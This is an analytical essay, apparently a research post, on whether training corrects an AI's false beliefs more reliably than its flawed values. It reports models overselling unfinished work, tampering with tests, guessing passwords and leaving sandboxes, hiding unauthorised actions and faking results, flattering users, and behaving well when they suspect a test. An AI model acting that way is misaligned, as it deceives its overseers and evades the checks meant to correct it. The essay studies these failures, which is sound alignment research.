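The published replies to the essay were few and mostly sympathetic. One reader added examples from AI Village, a project in which AI agents work together in public. Agents there had marked hacking challenges as completed without solving them. Another reader asked what Greenblatt would find in a recent attempt to automate safety research, and expected a lot of cheating along with real progress. The more serious disagreement is with Anthropic's own documents, which describe both models as well aligned. Greenblatt thinks the descriptions differ partly because his tasks are unusual and partly because Anthropic fits its models to its own measures.

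Anthropic has since built stronger models, including Mythos Preview in April 2026, which it called its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. Greenblatt had not used it but guessed from the published documents that it was only somewhat better aligned, partly because its measured rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks had hardly changed.

Later evidence shows that related problems persist, though it doesn't settle whether overselling has declined. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a simulated research task in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed them in 11. In one run, it altered files so that an experiment appeared to work, although the model had not applied the treatment being tested. The researchers had chosen scenarios likely to produce failures, so these figures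 don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic warned investors in October that misaligned behaviour by its models could compromise its safety research, and that AI systems assigned to assess other models had also misbehaved.

These three sources are not fully independent. Bowkis and colleagues cite Greenblatt's essay as evidence of overselling, and Greenblatt thanks two of METR's three reviewers for comments or discussions. Counting the three as independent would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake with the ten papers.

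### The same grade for a false belief and a dishonest report

Suppose a company asks an agent to assess its next model, and the agent reports a 0.6% chance of scheming when the evidence supports 17%. The agent may have overlooked the theory that all ten papers share, and so believe its own figure. Or it may have noticed the theory and left it out because confident reports get better grades. The report is identical in both cases, so training rewards both the mistake and the dishonesty if the grader misses the shared theory, and penalises both if the grader catches it. The belief–value asymmetry instead predicts that training should correct the false belief but not the dishonesty.

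Some evidence in Greenblatt's essay favours the asymmetry. When he asked an agent directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. The agent that set up the computers also knew that the script had failed. In these cases the models had accurate beliefs but still gave misleading reports, as the asymmetry predicts.

However, these beliefs were about whether a script had run or a step was missing, which is easy to check. The models' honest answers to direct questions are also easy to check, so training could have shaped those as well. Where checking was harder, beliefs were less accurate too. AI reviewers that had not done the work came to accept false accounts of it, and Greenblatt often couldn't tell whether a model was hiding a flaw or had failed to see one.

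The claim about what capable minds converge on holds up better for this question. An AI with its own goals would want to know whether its successor would share them, and Carlsmith expects that an AI that escaped human control would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. Such an AI would have a reason to notice that ten papers depended on one theory, even if no trainer had rewarded it for noticing, but it would not have the same reason to tell its developers.

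## AI values that are cheap to check

Developers can check some of an AI's values almost as easily as they check its arithmetic. It takes seconds to see that a model has praised a terrible business plan, and not much longer to find that it passed a coding test by tampering with the test. If ease of checking determines how well training corrects a belief or value, training should correct these values about as well as it corrects beliefs that are easy to check. If the claimed asymmetry between beliefs and values is real, training should correct them less well, or change only how the model behaves when someone is grading it.

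### The dispute over training signals

In the debate over GPT-4, a commentator who writes as 1a3orn argued that reality "bites back" through whatever loss function the developers choose. On this view, if half of the training and test examples reward a model for doing the right thing, it will be penalized as much for wrong preferences as for false beliefs, so it should learn to act as people want.

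MIRI's side replied with a thought experiment about an AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, but comes to believe that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds. It would behave in training just like an AI that really wanted diamonds, so no reward based on behaviour could favour one over the other.

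In an answer mainly about other points, 1a3orn argued that models get something like wants only from the behaviour that training reinforces, and that they won't develop a particular kind of coherence unless training rewards it. An AI that makes diamonds for the sake of pi has to form a long-range plan and stick to it, which it seems unlikely to learn by accident from short tasks. Learning it becomes more likely as developers train models on long tasks that reward planning.

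MIRI's side also argued that skills reinforce one another in a way that values don't. For example, whatever makes an AI better at some Atari games tends to make it better at others, but won't make it care more about diamonds. 1a3orn replied that skills improve together only because of how training works, which developers control. On this view, the same training can teach a model not to throw coffee at someone who asks for a cup and not to kill everyone when asked for a cure for cancer.

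The sharpest disagreement was over MIRI's claim that having half a set of good values doesn't push an AI towards the rest. 1a3orn argues that training does push it, because training corrects finer errors as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie, but not that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will lose reward on that case and learn the exception. Similarly, a simulated robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk.

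That is right as long as somebody includes the case about Nazis and grades it correctly. 1a3orn's mechanism can therefore complete a set of values only in the cases that are checked, and MIRI's side pointed out that nobody can give a thumbs-down to an AI that has destroyed the world. If the shared-reasoning argument is right, beliefs can be corrected even in cases that nobody checks.

These answers all concern what training corrects. Another commenter tried to extend them to capable minds in general, arguing that bad goals also meet resistance outside training, because others may destroy or modify an agent whose goals threaten them. But such an agent could compromise with others or hide its goals without changing what it wants.

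### Is judging easier than achieving?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that an AI's ability to judge outcomes should generalise further than its ability to bring them about. If so, graders should be able to keep up with the models they grade. He gave several reasons:

- Reward models, which score answers during training, are often just a small network or a single layer on top of the main model, and they still work well.
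- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and usually lose little. A system that is unsure how to achieve something has to explore, which is harder to do well.
- Checking a mathematical proof is generally much easier than finding one.
- Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults seldom get into trouble by mistaking a bad outcome for a good one.

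The reward layer's small size is a weaker argument than it looks, because the layer relies on what the large model underneath has already learned. Even if a reward model accurately predicts what people approve of, the model it trains may not care about their values. Millidge admitted that he did not fully understand how training instils values in an agent, and warned that a powerful model could find answers that a weaker reward model overrates.

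Millidge's comparison with people assumes that the judge can see what an action led to. Someone who took bad medical advice can tell that being ill is bad, but may never find out that the advice caused the illness. Judging is easy only when such consequences are visible, so his case is strongest for values that are easy to check.

Even there, his later writing is less optimistic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (August 2026) is about models that score well by means their developers didn't intend. He says this behaviour has become substantially worse and more sophisticated as developers have scaled up training, and that it appears to be the first kind of misalignment that could be seriously dangerous.

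### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

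Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its published rules for its models discouraged flattery and its staff had discussed the risk. The company went with the users' reactions and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

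The flattery lasted five days, a short time compared with most of the mistaken beliefs about inflation, deterrence or Japan's surrender. But training had produced it, and OpenAI removed it by going back to an older model. The episode is good evidence that people notice flattery quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether more training would have removed it. Later models provide better evidence on that. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flatters markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, though it adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests the opposite fault.

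Flattery is easy to detect if someone looks for it, but OpenAI had used a different easy check in the reward, a user's click, which is a poor guide to whether the answer helped the user. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the blog entry *30th April 2025* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Measuring whether months of agreeable advice leave someone better off is about as hard as measuring the effect of a diet.

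Clicks like these can also make a model's beliefs less accurate. A user who is wrongly sure that a quotation comes from Einstein may give a thumbs-up to a model that agrees and a thumbs-down to one that corrects the mistake. The clicks then reward both a false statement and the bad habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

### Cheating on coding tests

A model can pass the automatic tests on its code by solving the problem, but it can also pass them by finding the answers in a hidden file, altering the tests, or writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. People can often spot these shortcuts by reading the record of what the model did, yet models keep taking them.

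*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review MIRI published in September, collects recent measurements of how often AI models cheat. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. In June the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably help. In a 2025 METR experiment, the cheating rate was 80% without any such instruction, 80% when the model was asked not to cheat, and 95% when it was asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended.

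Cheating earns reward in training much less often than models attempt it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using a second model to screen samples of training episodes for cheating. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes. The models compared attempted to cheat in 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of attempts.

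Two other sources help show the trend. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives results on coding problems with no honest solution. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment the model isn't supposed to leave. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by leaving it.

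| Behaviour | Earlier Claude models | Later Claude model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward in training | 0.12% to 0.44% (Opus 4.6 to Fable 5) | 0.06% (Mythos 5.1) | Anthropic |
| False final report on its own work in training | 0.59% (Opus 4.6) | 0.18% (Mythos 5.1) | Anthropic |
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | 45% (Opus 4.6) | 37.5% (Mythos Preview) | *Reward Hacking* |
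| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% (Opus 4.6) | 20% (Mythos Preview) | *Reward Hacking* |
| Using files or credentials outside the sandbox | 39% (Mythos 5), 21% (Mythos 5.1) | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) | Help Net Security |

Every row shows an improvement, including a fall from 39% to 3.1%. But all the models come from one company, and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

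Rogero finds no clear trend across the industry in how often models cheat. Cursor's report found that more capable models cheated more, except for OpenAI's. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Anthropic's models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less. The methods of cheating have clearly become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were given.

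Cheating survives on hard tasks partly because honest work rarely succeeds there. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and passes 5% of the time by honest work and 30% of the time by cheating. If graders catch a fraction *c* of the successful cheats and give them no reward, the average reward for cheating is 0.3 × (1 − *c*). Honest work earns more only if graders catch more than five in six of those cheats. On an easier task, where honest work passes 40% of the time, it earns more even if graders catch none. This fits a finding in Rogero's review that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start again on harder versions.

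Training can also reinforce failed attempts to cheat, because the algorithm often rewards an episode as a whole. If a model looks for the hidden tests, finds nothing and then solves the problem honestly, training makes the whole sequence more likely, including the search. Developers can prevent this with a separate penalty, but they have to notice the search first.

Anthropic initially failed to notice that some of its computer-use training tasks rewarded cheating. In some, the model faced a login screen without a password and could earn reward by guessing common ones such as "admin123". The habit spread to a later test with login screens, where all of Anthropic's released models tried to guess or find credentials every time, and Mythos 5.1 used more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. On other new computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated or did something similar about 15% of the time. When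 Anthropic audited these training tasks, it flagged around half of them as encouraging cheating or leaving room for it, and withdrew them from future runs. Its earlier quality checks had missed the problem partly because they used weaker models, which couldn't find the tricks.

Someone who thinks the asymmetry depends on how much effort checking takes can compare those tasks to a mathematics test with errors in its answer key. Training on that key would teach a model false beliefs, just as training on the login screens taught bad conduct. The asymmetry's defenders can reply that the flawed tasks presumably still made the model better at using computers, as they would predict.

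### How one bad lesson spreads

Experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training changes a model's conduct on many unrelated subjects, provide evidence on whether values change together. In the original study, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a coding model from Alibaba.

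The broader misbehavior did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained the models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The second comparison is more informative because the code was flawed in both cases. Writing flawed code is helpful when it's for a security lesson, but not when a programmer slips it into a customer's program. The models trained on insecure code without the educational framing seem to have learned something general about what sort of assistant gives such answers, and then acted like that assistant elsewhere.

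Anthropic found that learning to cheat can have a similar effect. It gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program stop early with a code that signals success, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. As Rogero recounts, the model became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Reading the documents alone did not cause this. In a comparison run on the same tasks, a penalty discouraged cheating and the model's misalignment scores did not rise.

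These results count against the claim that values, unlike skills, don't change together. They also suggest that an easy check can protect values it doesn't test, since penalising one kind of cheating kept other values from getting worse. Cheating doesn't always affect other values, though. Researchers who ran some of the same tests on an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 found no sign of this effect, but successful cheating had also stayed rare in that model's training.

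The experiments give less support to the idea that a model with half the right values will tend to acquire the rest. When Anthropic trained its misaligned model further on human feedback, the model behaved well in casual chats but still misbehaved on more complex tasks. Its good behavior did not fully carry over from the kinds of tasks graders had checked to those they hadn't, as MIRI's side would expect. Similarly, in the forecasting results, training on near-term questions improved some longer-range answers but not others.

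Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable was a more successful remedy. The model still learned to cheat, but its wider misbehaviour fell sharply, as it did when insecure code was presented as educational. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why this works, and that the method has known gaps. The result implies that what a model learns from an act depends partly on what the act suggests about whoever performs it, so a grader who looks only at the act may teach the model something unintended.

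### Right behaviour and right motives

A grader can tell whether a model cheated much more easily than why it did or didn't. A model that wants to help users and one that wants high grades will behave alike as long as graders reward whatever helps users, just as Sargent's two economic theories made the same predictions as long as the central bank kept to one rule. More observations under the same grading system won't show which model is which.

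Sargent's theories could be told apart when the rule changed, and researchers have tried a similar test on motives. In a 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, researchers trained versions of o3 to hold particular assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward. They then tested the model in cases where human instructions and the grader conflicted. According to Rogero, it strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. Motives can therefore be checked, but doing so took a purpose-built experiment, and the result covers one family of models in situations the researchers chose.

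Models' written reasoning is easier to collect but provides weaker evidence. Anthropic found that early in its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 referred to a grader in most of its long coding episodes, even though the instructions hadn't mentioned one. By the end of training on alignment and helpfulness, the rate in those episodes was around 5%. A model that thinks about a grader may just be trying to work out what the task requires, and Anthropic believes most of the flagged cases involved no attempt to exploit the grader.

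People who study current models disagree about why the models cheat. Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects a fairly general drive to appear successful, which would also explain the overselling he described on hard-to-check work. Others see a collection of habits that earned reward in training and persist where they no longer help. They point out that a model may readily agree that a user dislikes some behaviour and then continue it, which would be odd if it were seeking that user's approval. The difference matters because developers can remove a habit by checking the situations in which it occurs, but a model that pursues apparent success might respond to the same checks by cheating in situations they don't cover.

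A model's values are even harder to check when it recognises that it is being tested. The news site Transformer raised the concern that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is unusually aware of being tested, might behave well only to pass. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

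Beliefs can also be right for the wrong reasons. Rogero describes a 2018 study of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. This produced many correct answers on familiar scans, so training did not discourage it, but the models did much worse on unfamiliar ones. The New York typhoid doctor's predictions were also correct for the wrong reason.

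A pneumonia model can pass every check on its answers and still have learned a shortcut instead of how to recognise pneumonia, just as an AI can pass every check on its conduct when its goal is to compute digits of pi. In both cases, what lies behind the output is harder to check than the output itself. But anyone with scans from another hospital could expose the pneumonia models' shortcut, whereas an AI with a hidden goal may have a reason to behave well in the cases its developers use to look for that goal. It will probably get better at recognising those cases as it becomes more capable.

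## Which dividing line fits the cases

The table below compares the seven cases. Verdicts count as independent if they don't merely repeat one another.

| Case | Fact or value | Delay | Independent verdicts | Confounded? | Rewarded meanwhile | Errors corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News events weeks ahead (AI forecasters) | Fact | Days to 90 days | Hundreds or more | Hardly | The outcome itself | Largely |
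| Nuclear weapons and borders 25 years ahead | Fact | 5 to 25 years | A few dozen at most | Hardly | Nothing in particular | Slowly |
| Cause of the 2021–23 inflation | Fact | No verdict so far | One episode in forty years | Heavily | Approval of colleagues or graders | Not yet |
| Japan's surrender without the atomic bombs | Fact | Never | None directly | Heavily | Agreement of other historians | Overconfidence, in part |
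| Whether deterrence prevented a great-power war | Fact | Until it fails | One long peace | Heavily | Advice that experts approve of | No |
| Whether the next AI is safe | Fact | Months, or until a disaster | A few model generations | Heavily | Reports that look reassuring | Rarely |
| Flattery and cheating by AI models | Value | Seconds to days | Thousands | Hardly for conduct, heavily for motive | Graders' scores and users' clicks, mistakes included | Reduced, not removed |

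If the dividing line is between facts and values, errors should have gone away in every row except flattery and cheating. If it is between what is easy to check and what is hard to check, they should have gone away only for near-term news and for flattery and cheating.

Both sides expect good forecasts of near-term news, so that row doesn't help decide between them. The fact–value line also fits the 25-year forecasts, if slow correction counts. It fits inflation, deterrence and AI safety poorly. It does little better on Japan's surrender, where historians have weakened an overconfident claim without agreeing on a replacement. It also doesn't explain why later models flatter and cheat less.

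How hard something is to check explains those rows better, but two cases fit poorly. Specialists did well at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, although hardly anyone had been scored on forecasts that long. Models still cheat on coding tests, though a person who reads the record can often spot the cheating.

The usual explanation for the cheating is that developers rewarded something else, such as passing the tests, and didn't use the check that would have exposed the cheating. That is probably right, but it could excuse any failure. The claim stays testable only if researchers judge the quality of the check used in the reward before they see what the model learned.

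In one recent experiment, the reward did target the fault. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to users' tricks for getting round a model's rules. On average, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. Those figures come from the benchmarks the methods trained on, but Anthropic also found that the best method made the model safer in a separate audit of longer conversations and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. So conduct responds very well to training when it can be scored easily and accurately.

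Seven hand-picked cases can't settle which dividing line fits best. Most things a model believes are easy to check, such as the capital of Germany, so the fact–value line would fit a random sample of beliefs much better. The uncorrected cases also have several problems at once, such as rare and confounded verdicts, and the table can't show which one contributes most to the lack of correction. The table also records what happened to particular people and models, which is only weak evidence about what a far more capable mind would conclude.

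### A faulty habit and a taste for flattery

The best recent defence of the fact–value line comes from Lucius Bushnaq, who researches the inner workings of neural networks and wrote the August 2026 Goodfire essay on why alignment generalises badly. His defence is about errors that a system corrects without a trainer.

Suppose that, by accident, almost every logarithm problem in a model's training data has an answer beginning with 2. The model learns the method, because it has to get the other digits right, but it also picks up a habit of starting with 2. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.908, and the model might give 2.908. When it later uses such a figure to calculate how a suspension bridge behaves in a storm, the results make no sense, so it looks for the error, finds it, and repeats the calculation without the habit. It may catch the mistake much sooner by raising *e* to the power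 2.908, which gives about 18 instead of 1,000.

Suppose the developers want to teach the model to be nice, but their graders give slightly higher marks to flattery. The model ends up wanting to do things that seem nice, and also wanting to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice that it has both desires, but Bushnaq argues that it has no particular reason to remove the one the developers didn't intend. It might decide that it dislikes flattering people, but it might equally decide that it dislikes being nice, or merge the two into a new trait. Its decision will depend on what it already wants, and the bridge has no bearing on that.

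He draws the same contrast in people. A rush of adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers but is a nuisance in a mathematics exam, so students learn to calm themselves. But hardly anyone treats contraception as a fault to correct.

This argument is better than one comparing logarithms with a deeply hidden motive, because both of the model's faults began as accidents of training and the model can detect both. Both are therefore easy to check, yet the model has a reason to repair only one.

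### What self-correction depends on

Bushnaq writes that smart systems tend to fix their mistakes "so long as you can see that what you're doing isn't working". A failed bridge is easy to see, but a habit of blaming every surge in prices on excess demand can be hard to detect. Suppose a supply problem causes a surge, and a system with this habit advises a central bank to raise interest rates. If the supply problem then clears up by itself, inflation falls and the advice appears to have worked, so the system sees no failure to fix.

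For beliefs like that one, adding the condition means accepting the point about checking. Bushnaq could answer that a smart system doesn't have to wait for a failure, because it can notice that an idea conflicts with other things it knows. Mathematics is the best example, since mathematicians built most of their subject before any computer could check a proof, and they threw out many bad ideas along the way. But a trained reader can check each step of a proof, which makes mathematics one of the easiest subjects to check. Religion is closer to the hard cases. Clever people have looked for inconsistencies in every major religion for centuries, and most believers still keep the one they were born into.

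The condition doesn't concede anything about what happens once a fault is visible. The system repairs its logarithms because the mistake costs it something. Someone else has to repair its taste for flattery, and that person has to notice it first. A commenter in *Will capabilities generalise more* makes a related point about developers: the feedback that matters is whatever a human eventually looks at to find out whether something has gone wrong. (A system might also drop the flattery because it gets in the way of something it wants more, such as giving advice that works. But then its other values have to be good already.)

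Current models' parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a model that notices its logarithm habit during one task will still have it at the start of the next, unless it keeps notes or its developers train it on the record of that task.

### Wanting the truth without having the evidence

Much of the argument still holds. True beliefs help a system achieve almost any goal, and this includes beliefs it can't check. Knowing whether deterrence works would help both an AI with the goal of preventing wars and an AI with the goal of winning one, but neither has a comparable reason to adopt the other's goal.

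But wanting the truth doesn't supply evidence. Suppose a system has to choose between two policies. The first yields 100 if demand caused the inflation and nothing if supply did, and the second yields the reverse. The system assigns a 60% probability to demand, so it chooses the first policy, which has an expected yield of 60. Knowing the truth would raise the expected yield to 100, which makes the truth worth 40.

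What the system can actually buy is a report from some source. If the source names the right cause 80% of the time, following it raises the expected payoff to 80, so the report is worth 20. If the source is right only 55% of the time, the report is worth nothing. Even when it blames supply, the chance that demand was responsible falls only to

0.6 × 0.45 / (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) ≈ 0.55,

and the system sticks with the demand policy.

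The system's goal of finding the truth is equally strong in both examples. A more capable system might find better sources or learn more from the ones it has, as palaeontologists did when they learned to infer colour from fossil feathers. How much it can learn this way depends on how much information has survived.

The motive also covers only the beliefs that affect the system's goals. An AI that only wants more digits of pi has little use for a theory of inflation, unless it needs one to pay for its computers. Present models may not have much of this motive either. Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that they seemed barely to try on the tasks that were hardest to check, whereas a system that badly wanted the right answer for its own purposes would try hard on them.

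So the distinction between facts and values still marks a real difference in motive when the question is what capable minds converge on. It is much less useful for predicting how training will affect a belief that nobody can score.

### Checks that are tied to general ability

Bushnaq first set out his argument as a reply in an online discussion, and that version suggests a third dividing line. He wrote that some things that are easy to measure go together with general ability, but "nothing currently easy to measure couples to general alignment". A model has to be good at reasoning to do very well on mathematics with an answer key, and even cheating takes some ingenuity if the checker is good. But a capable model can get a perfect score on a test of its values by working out what the testers hope to see, whether or not it cares about those things.

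In the essay he goes further and suggests that training may select against good values. An AI that really had them probably wouldn't tell graders everything they wanted to hear. It might also question whether solving ten million calculus problems was the best use of its time, and lose to a system with stranger goals that kept working. He offers no measurements for this, so it remains a plausible guess.

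On this third view, the dividing line is whether an easy check rewards something that is useful well beyond the check. This explains the nuclear forecasts, which the difficulty of checking didn't, because they drew partly on engineering knowledge that other people have tested many times. It also fits the dispute over inflation, since economists can predict next month's prices fairly well without knowing what caused last year's inflation.

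But some checks on conduct also seem to affect behaviour they don't test. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, models trained to behave badly in one narrow area also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, and penalising one kind of cheating kept other behaviour from getting worse. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, whose group studies the effect, describes a "dial" inside AI models that controls how evil they are. If something like that exists, an easy check on one kind of conduct could affect many others. The improvement in Anthropic's separate audit also suggests that checks can have these wider effects. "Nothing" therefore seems too strong for conduct. But Bushnaq's main worry is about what a model wants, and a mechanism that controls behaviour might not control that.

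A test can select for a quality it doesn't measure, to a degree that depends on how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose developers train many versions of a model and keep one that scores 2 standard deviations above average on an easy-to-run test. If the test has a correlation of *r* with a quality they can't measure, and both are normally distributed, that version will on average be 2*r* standard deviations above average on that quality. With *r* = 0.8 they gain 1.6, and with *r* = 0.1 they gain 0.2. If *r* is −0.4, about the correlation Merrill and colleagues found between general ability and long-range measles forecasts, they lose 0.8. The correlation can also weaken as developers train harder on the test, because the model finds ways to raise its score that are unrelated to the quality they care about.

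Nobody can measure *r* without some verdicts on the quality itself, and people lack those verdicts for the cause of the inflation or a model's motives. The third line may well be the most accurate, but it is hard to apply in advance to the cases where people most need it.

### Training on what can be checked and hoping for the rest

The AI researcher Leo Gao has turned this difficulty into a rule for judging safety plans. Many plans, he writes, include a step in which training on one set of cases is supposed to carry over magically to very different ones. Developers train a model on behaviour they can verify as good or bad, then "hope and pray" that it behaves where they can't verify anything. Research on what happens inside models can involve the same step. Some researchers train one model to explain another's internal activity, but they can train it only on questions whose answers they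 can already confirm another way, and for those questions they didn't need the explanation.

Gao thinks a good plan should avoid the step, need less magic than rival plans, or include enough testing for people to understand the step well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is an example of such testing. The company took a model similar to o4-mini and, before training it for ability, added a stage of training on fictional stories in which AIs choose the right action. The aim was to measure how that stage affects the finished model, including when it works as an agent.

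Gao's examples are about good conduct, but his rule applies equally to beliefs. A forecaster trained to predict next month's news relies on the same step when it answers questions about 2050. One reader replied that many predictions about AI progress rely on it too.

Another reader thought the rule could prove too much. Anyone who dismissed such steps in advance would have expected neural networks to fail, yet training on enough good examples worked for predicting text. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a similar case about values. Image models don't classify pictures quite as people do, and certain doctored images fool only the models, but the models can still be reliable enough. Perhaps an AI with a tangle of strange inner drives can also behave well enough in new situations, and developers' success so far gives some comfort.

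It does give some, mostly about situations that resemble the ones already tested. The standard in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is higher than good behaviour where people can check. It requires models to behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where checking is impossible. Researchers can extend their tests by leaving some answers, or some kinds of misconduct, out of training and seeing whether the training carries over to them. They can do this for both beliefs and conduct, but there will always be some cases of each that they can't score.

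### Beliefs that people take on trust

Philosophers and psychologists have a similar debate about people. Some think that religious and ideological beliefs are a different kind of mental state from ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that the milk has run out. On this view, ordinary beliefs respond to evidence and guide what people do, while religious and ideological ones mainly signal loyalty to a group. Joseph Sommer, in *In the Mind or in the World?* (2026), instead attributes the difference to how easily people can get at the evidence. A person can check for milk by looking in the fridge, but the evidence about God or the economy is scattered, so each person sees only part of it and people go on disagreeing. His argument resembles the objection to the belief–value asymmetry, because both replace a difference in kind with a difference in access to evidence.

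The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer* (2026), agrees with Sommer that there is only one kind of belief and that it always aims at truth. But he thinks scattered evidence is a small part of the explanation and deference is the main part. People get most of these beliefs from others they consider better judges, and they reasonably ignore an argument against such a belief if they think their experts would already have considered it. They disagree largely because they trust different experts.

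Deference and scattered evidence usually occur together, so Levy looks for cases with one but not the other. Everything needed to judge a mathematical proof is on the page, but most people still have to take a mathematician's word for it. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three. When Marilyn vos Savant explained this in *Parade* magazine, she received more than 10,000 letters deriding her, some from people with doctorates in mathematics. The letter writers had all the evidence but would have done better to defer to her.

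Levy adds two causes. People often hold a belief without knowing what follows from it, as when someone accepts evolution but reasons about animals in ways that contradict it. And some people report beliefs they don't hold. In a survey by Levy and his colleagues, 104 people endorsed an invented theory that the Canadian military was secretly developing giant, super-intelligent raccoons. Of those people, 68% also called man-made global warming a hoax, compared with 14% of the 940 who rejected the raccoon theory.

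Levy's argument helps the objection by showing how experience could correct some beliefs and not others even if they are all the same kind of state. But it also gives people who favour difficulty of checking as the dividing line some reason for doubt. Levy thinks Sommer mistook a property that usually accompanies the real cause for the cause itself, and difficulty of checking could be another such property. In every row of the table where errors of fact persisted, nearly everybody relies on what other people have written.

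Language models rely on other people's checks for almost all their beliefs. A model learns both the boiling point of water and a theory of inflation from text, but many people have measured the boiling point. An easy check improves a model's beliefs only if somebody has carried it out and then written down the result or put it into the training reward. Ease of checking predicts correction fairly well because people carry out easy checks more often.

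The proof and the three doors also show that how hard a belief is to check depends on who is checking. A specialist might check in an hour a proof that someone else would need years of study to follow. A more capable AI could therefore check for itself many things that people now take on trust, which supports the expectation that capable minds will converge. Greater capability would help much less with Japan's surrender, because skill can't replace evidence that never existed.

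### Whether a value can have a verdict

Calling a value hard to check assumes there is something to check, and philosophers disagree about that. Moral realists believe there are moral facts, so cruelty, for example, would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. If they are right, a value can be mistaken, and values may be one more kind of belief that is hard to check. They would be among the hardest, because no experiment can test them directly and people have to rely on argument. But a mind that could work out the true cause of a period of inflation from poor evidence might then work out what is right in much the same way.

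The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has become more hopeful along these lines. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he used to focus on mathematical proofs that AI systems are safe. He still values such proofs, but now thinks the crucial question is whether aligned AIs can recognise shared notions of good and resist the bad incentives from training on checks a model can game. He has lowered his estimate of the chance of disaster to 5%.

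Moral facts would not be enough by themselves, because an AI might know that cruelty is wrong and not care, just as it can know what people approve of and not care. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. If that is also true of AI, better moral beliefs would bring somewhat better motives, though stronger motives could still override them, as they often do in people.

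If there are no moral facts, developers can't find out whether an ultimate goal is correct, however much they spend. They can only compare what an AI does with a standard they have chosen. The fact–value line then marks a difference that doesn't depend on how hard a claim is to check. Whether Japan would have surrendered by November 1945 may well have a right answer that nobody will ever know, but "should the share price rise, whatever else happens?" would have no right answer. This difference doesn't affect training, because gradient descent changes a model in response to its score, and it makes the same change whether the standard behind the score is true, false or neither.

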